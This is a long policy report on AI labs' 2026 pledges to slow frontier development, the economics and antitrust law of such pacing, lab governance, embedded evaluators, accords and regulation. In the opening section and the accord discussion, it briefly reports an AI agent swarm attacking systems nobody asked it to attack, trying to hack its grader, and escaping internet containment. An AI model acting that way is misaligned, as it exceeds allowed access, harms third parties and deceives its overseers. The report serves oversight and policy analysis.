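On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which models improve. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable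 swarm with the same flaws could take over much of the internet.

The essay proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that parts of this were "legally challenging" and needed government support.
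- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, labs would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

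Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development on the day it came out (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis also supported it. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hoffman wrote that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part in a joint arrangement.

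*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three labs had therefore begun talks before Amodei's essay appeared.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement but pointed out that other forces still favoured faster development. These include the labs' own contracts, since Anthropic owes its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars however slowly it develops its models.

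### What the labs did next

In the following months, companies slowed down individually. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

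Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

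Anthropic's six-week delay may give everyone else very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a common rule would.

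Amodei presented the delay as a first step towards legislation, which would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On that view, the delay matters mainly if others follow. Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on recruits telling the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. That may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice. But a rival that matched a six-week delay would give up six weeks of progress on its largest model, and would want to know that Anthropic had really stopped.

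### When two rivals would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, at a constant speed g. If g = 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

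No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, λ, may rise as the leader moves further past the threshold, but the simplest version of the model keeps it constant.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms develop at full speed, their profits therefore grow at α − β a year. Firms also value later profits less, at a discount rate r. Suppose the two start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. As a multiple of its current annual profit, each firm is then worth:

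- if both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
- if both keep to the speed of safety research: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing together is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the hazard the firms avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 4%, pacing cuts profit growth from 4% to 2% a year, so firms gain from pacing if the hazard is above 2% a year. With r = 6%, pacing makes each firm worth 25 times its current profit. Racing makes it worth 33 times at a hazard of 1%, 25 times at 2% and 20 times at 3%.

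This comparison shows which shared future the firms would prefer, but they may not get it, because each firm chooses only its own speed. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down alone loses the growth without that benefit. If α = 10% and β = 6%, the leader loses 2% a year when both firms slow down and 5% when it slows down alone.

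| Hazard once the frontier passes the threshold | Equilibrium in this example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only | Even joint restraint costs the firms more than it saves them |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing | Restraint pays if the rival can be expected to hold back too |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not racing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

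In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Public statements like those of 12 September could therefore matter even without a contract, by changing those expectations. Misjudging a rival can also do little harm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that holds back until a rival that never stops racing catches up ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

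Pacing also becomes harder the further capabilities have moved beyond the safety threshold. Two tied firms above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, and they face the hazard and lose growth while they wait. At a hazard of 3% in the example above, they would wait up to about five years, but would race if safety research needed longer.

Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, because the firms have less growth to give up. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to more safety work by racing harder. Safety work in that model only reduces the danger of going fast, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it also raises the speed at which a firm can go without any danger.

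A close contest also helps rivals slow down together, although in *Racing to the Precipice* it can make labs reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then the two advance together. The leader has to give up its lead, which is easier when the lead is small, as it was between Anthropic and OpenAI in October.

The model is much less reassuring for everyone else, because the firms count only their own profits. A hazard of 1.9% a year, which adds up to a 17% chance of disaster over ten years, is just inside the range where they always race. A society that valued its survival more than the two companies' profits would want them to slow down long before they wanted to.

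The model also has only two firms, and a third could spoil the arrangement by overtaking both. Moonshot's best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public models in December. If the leaders halved their speed and Moonshot didn't, it would catch up in about six months. Catching up might take longer, since the leaders have unreleased models and a lab that trains partly on their models' answers would also slow down.

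### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A lab can use a new AI system internally before the public knows it exists. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the lead is permanent.

How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. In the example above, they can keep pacing with a delay of up to about nine years if the hazard is 3% a year, but only about ten months if it is 2.1%. Openness therefore matters most when both firms only slightly prefer pacing. These periods are this long because the example assumes that profits grow by 4% a year. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, which may be closer to the AI industry, ten months would become one month.

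A lab could therefore gain by revealing its internal progress, provided its rivals do the same. This is the best commercial argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step. These evaluators could confirm that a lab's largest training run had stopped, which no outsider can tell from its public models. Fudenberg and Koh name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of organisation that could do this.

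*Racing to the Precipice* seems to recommend the opposite, since labs in its model are safest when they know nothing about one another's ability. Each lab chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do, so from knowing that a rival is close, a lab learns only how many precautions it must drop to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so information lets them punish a rival that stops cooperating, and the threat of punishment keeps both cooperating.

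AI labs respond to one another all the time, but a lab that believed the next model would settle the race might treat it as a single, final contest. An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting whether a lab had kept to the agreed limit without disclosing its exact test results.

In the model, one way to sustain pacing is for both firms to race forever if either departs from it. The model's firms never misread the evidence, but real labs could mistake a rival's efficiency gain for cheating and restart a race that neither wanted. A workable pact would therefore need a way to investigate before anyone retaliates.

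### What competition law forbids

US law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, in any form. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two main ways courts apply this rule. They condemn some agreements *per se*, meaning without examining their actual effects. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

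A joint delay of new models looks a lot like a restriction of output. Felstead examines four versions of one such scheme to show how much depends on the design. Under the scheme, which comes from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), labs stop developing certain models after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
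|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable, and a court might condemn it *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Still a risk, but labs would have a better case for the rule of reason |
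| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Whether a joint slowdown is illegal depends mainly on whether the companies agreed to it. Courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour as illegal merely because competitors watch and respond to each other. Two labs that slowed down in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, each because it could see the other holding back, might therefore stay within the law. But companies tend to talk about such things first. When one publicly offers to slow down if others do, and the others publicly accept, a court may see the exchange as a negotiation.

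Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the rule of reason does not permit the argument that competition itself is harmful. A lab that defended a pact to slow down by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

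The labs might do better by comparing themselves with sports teams. Courts accept that teams must agree on rules, since they would otherwise have no game to sell. Judges may also hesitate to condemn a new type of agreement. But labs can sell frontier models without a pact, so the comparison works only if a lab can show that joint rules give customers something that companies acting separately could not.

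Much safety cooperation carries far less antitrust risk. Labs can test each other's models, report incidents to each other and develop common safety standards. Congress has told courts to judge the work of standards organisations by the rule of reason. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. They would risk breaking antitrust law if they also discussed prices or unreleased products. An agreement not to sell the safest models below a certain price would probably be illegal even if all the extra money went to safety research.

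In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might turn the promise into an unlawful agreement.

### The lawsuit

Private plaintiffs can also enforce these rules. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an order against the slowdown and treble damages, so $100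 million in proven harm would cost the companies $300 million.

The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It quotes no leaked emails and, as Stan recounts, alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal "in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. According to the complaint, Amodei's statement shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's shows that they went ahead anyway.

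The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 ruling they may not need to. It will be harder to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, because four executives can each decide independently that slower progress is wise, and Lehane's talks may have been about tests or standards rather than a slowdown. It is also unclear what subscribers lost, since OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days and followed a failure in its own systems.

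Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence. Hoffman recalls that in another crisis, three chief executives who feared their product might kill people discussed a temporary shutdown on a conference call, until the lawyers stepped in.

### Should the labs get an exemption?

Congress could remove the legal risk by exempting certain agreements from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. No exemption had become law when the consumers sued the next day.

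AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

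Ferguson has a point, because a company that obeys a legal limit on speed needs no exemption. But a sincere company might want both the limit and the exemption, because legislation can take years and Amodei expects dangerous capabilities within months.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI directly instead, arguing that the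 major developers had shown that their own incentives do not protect the public.

A letter would show the labs where the limits are, and the authorities could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. But it states only what the Department of Justice intends to do. Consumers like those in *Buist* could still sue, so a letter would reduce the legal risk of a pact for the labs but not remove it. Felstead also considers legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Such legislation could give stronger protection to a defined list of activities.

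### Is pacing a cover for a cartel?

A slowdown could be profitable even if AI posed no danger. Suppose four labs each spend $1 billion on a new model every four months. If they all agree to wait six months between models, each spends $2 billion a year instead of $3 billion. None loses customers to the others, since their models are all equally old. Customers pay the same prices but get slower improvement.

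The cartel charge comes from people who otherwise agree on little. Cory Doctorow is a long-standing critic of big technology companies, and Ben Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in them. Fudenberg and Koh cite both as warning that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. Horowitz made the argument in *The fight over open source AI* (2026), and his firm was among the first to sign the Open Weights letter. The firm would gain from rules that leave room for new companies, while the leading labs would gain from rules that do not. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

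Even a sincere proposal to slow down can favour the company that makes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested slowing it. The company was also preparing to go public. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all.

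The labs might also be unable to run a cartel even if they wanted one. Hoffman compares the idea to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices, and considers an AI version unlikely because Zuckerberg would stay out and technology executives are fiercely competitive. The executives' competitiveness may not last, but the problem of companies staying out is structural, because Meta and the Chinese labs could sell better models to the cartel's customers. Members could also cheat by making progress in secret, which would be harder to detect than extra oil exports, since tankers can be counted.

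These obstacles apply just as much to an honest safety pact. If the labs cannot sustain a cartel that would directly make them money, they will struggle to sustain an agreement whose main benefit is avoiding a disaster. If Hoffman is right, a cartel is less of a worry, but voluntary pacing is also less likely to work.

### How to tell a safety pact from a cartel

Profit alone doesn't show whether an agreement to slow down is justified. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms pace themselves because it makes them richer, but the danger they avoid is real. The terms of an agreement are better evidence for judging it than the signers' motives.

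A safety pact should have a condition that ends it. If labs pause until a model passes a published test, or until they can contain it reliably, outsiders can see when the reason for the pause no longer applies. An agreement to release models less often, without linking this to any measured danger, would be more useful to a cartel. The same is true of an agreement that covers prices, customers or researchers' pay, since labs don't need to discuss any of these to delay a training run.

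The pact's effect on competition also depends on whether it limits how capable models may become or how fast each lab may improve them. If it sets a ceiling on capability that rises as safety improves, weaker labs can keep advancing until they reach it, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If every lab instead halves its speed, the leader stays ahead and newcomers take twice as long to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI would answer much of the criticism if they accepted a ceiling that let Meta or a start-up catch up with them.

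Someone other than the members should decide when the limit applies. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests, which leave little room for discretion, would strengthen the labs' legal case. These safeguards would also make it harder for the leaders to write a test that only a rival's model fails. An auditor the labs choose and pay would be less convincing than one who answers to a public authority.

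How the labs use the pause is also evidence of why they wanted it. A lab that wanted a pause for safety would move chips and researchers from capabilities to safety work while it lasted, and could let an auditor confirm this. If it moved them to advertising and sales, or kept the savings, the cartel explanation would be more plausible.

Finally, customers could watch the price of existing models. By Mozilla's figures, the price of a given level of ability has been falling roughly threefold a year. A lab that slows the development of stronger models can still serve its old ones more cheaply. Fewer new releases would reduce the pressure to cut prices, so a slightly slower decline would prove little. But if prices stopped falling while the cost of serving the models kept dropping, the labs would struggle to justify that on safety grounds.

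## Who can hold the companies to account?

Any pact to slow down, like each lab's own safety promises, would need someone who could check whether labs had kept their word and act if they had not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the general public most vulnerable. The people who decide how much risk to take therefore bear only part of it. Competition between developers and the centralisation of power were both among the five risks, out of 24, that the experts rated most severe.

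### Owners and boards

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors can dismiss its chief executive. At the leading American labs, a few people or a special body decide most of those elections.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board, as it tried to do in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them, and the founders normally decide the rest | The board |
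| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace it |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes between them | The board, which Page and Brin could replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | The board, but Musk could replace it |

The OpenAI Foundation held only about 26% of the for-profit company after the reorganisation of October 2025, but it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. Formally, no other lab has such a strong internal check. However, almost the same people sat on both boards after the reorganisation, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

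OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board could also dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. A board can see far more than any outsider, but it may be unable to enforce a decision that the staff and the main supplier of compute both reject.

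Anthropic divides control between its founders and the trust. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a single Class F share will give the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company sells to others. One fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders own about 240 million each, or about 10% of the company together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the vote on most matters. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

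The trust's own special share has no end date. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five seats is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can change who supervises the executives, but it cannot order them to withdraw a model. The founders and employees together could overrule the trust. It has not yet faced a public crisis like OpenAI's.

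Founder control can protect safety work, because investors cannot force a founder to release a model early, but it protects a reckless founder equally well. Dario Amodei could delay a training run, and Mark Zuckerberg could keep Meta out of a joint slowdown, without outside shareholders' permission.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts and describe its important contracts and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's debts to chip suppliers and its commitments to cloud companies comes from its prospectus.

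Ordinary shareholders will have little influence. Anthropic warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. It also counts as a "controlled company", so Nasdaq lets it have fewer independent directors than it requires of other companies.

The prospectus is also meant for investors, so a disaster that harmed other people belongs in it mainly because it could lower the share price. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and that AI companies should write a second prospectus for the public.

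Mowshowitz reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company announced the six-week training delay on its own. A prospectus is therefore a poor guide to how much profit a company will give up for safety, and it does not commit the company to giving up any.

A stock market listing makes one kind of lawsuit easier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which would cost $40 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

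OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The motive is reasonable, since a listed company has to explain a costly delay to investors every quarter. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and staying private lets it avoid the disclosures required of a listed company as well as the quarterly pressure.

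### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six evaluators had company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require redactions.

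Altman had promised similar access in September, after Amodei did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- METR will look for bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
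- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed, but Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let it remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

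In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could discourage the employees who have something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

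Within three weeks, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". That right does not make up for the missing access, but it prevents OpenAI from presenting a narrow review as a broad one.

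### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published three assessments of Anthropic since October. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on models acting against human intentions. It tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review predated the new access and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything.

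On 5 November METR published two more reports, both about AI's role in speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

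In August, Anthropic told the public in a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version said the speedup might plausibly exceed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without an evaluator inside the company, outsiders would have had no reason to question the public wording.

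Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, publishing the evidence could speed up the race. But rivalry also gives a lab a standing reason to keep evidence about its risks from the public.

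Such heavy redaction is avoidable. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint pilot. Apart from a few noted exceptions, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did not depend on redacted information.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry to be an effective check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR's findings since then weaken the worry that it would protect Anthropic, but they do not resolve the objection about authority. Unlike a bank supervisor, which can punish a bank and cannot be dismissed by it, METR can only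 publish its findings.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More authority would not solve this problem. A financial auditor compares accounts with established rules, but METR has to rely on judgement. Other researchers can improve that judgement only if they can see the evidence, so redaction does more damage than it would in an ordinary audit.

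### What the companies tell everyone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much companies disclose publicly. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the sources of training data, the compute used and the effects on users. The table shows selected scores from the May 2024 and December 2025 editions.

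| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies assessed | 58 | 41 |

The researchers changed many of the questions between the two editions and assessed a different group of companies, so the change in the average score overstates or understates the real change by an unknown amount. The ranking of companies within the 2025 edition is more informative. IBM's score shows that a large company can answer nearly all the questions, although IBM does not compete at the frontier and has fewer secrets that a rival would want. DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had all released open weights but scored poorly, because people who download a model cannot tell from it what data the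 company used or how the company tested it.

Like the safety grades discussed earlier, the index can embarrass a company but can't force it to do anything. It also covers products and published documents, so a company could score well and still say little about the unreleased models its staff use.

### Promises made to governments

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

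1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

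The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

Many of the accord's measures were not new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that leading labs already had internal controls and that these sometimes failed. For example, the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The outside auditor is the more valuable addition, and OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its embedded assessments. But the reports go no further than the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace the members of the committee that would have to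 question his decisions.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

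### Which laws have force?

Three laws place duties specifically on the developers of large models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What authorities or the public can see | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and notice of critical incidents within 15 days | Seek up to $1 million for each violation |
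| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and notice of incidents within 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 | Technical documents, and the results of the Commission's own tests | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and restrict or recall a model |

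California's law mainly makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer has to publish a framework and follow it, so it can break the law by breaking its own rules. But the company writes those rules and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from replacing its commitment to pause.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would equal about 35 minutes of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing. The law's other effects, such as publicity and whistleblower protection, probably matter more. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so the largest possible European fine would be about $12 billion.

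The laws also cover different models. The EU's strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ training operations and California's at more than 10²⁶. The example training run described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁵, would fall under the EU's strictest duties but outside California's law. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Only the European law gives an authority clear power to take a frontier model off the market, and it applies only in Europe. That power is new, so it is unclear how readily the Commission would use it against a product that many European companies depend on. The state laws have already encouraged fuller safety frameworks, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

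### How the companies influence their overseers

The companies also spend money to shape the rules. For 2025, Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Those sums leave out state lobbying and election spending.

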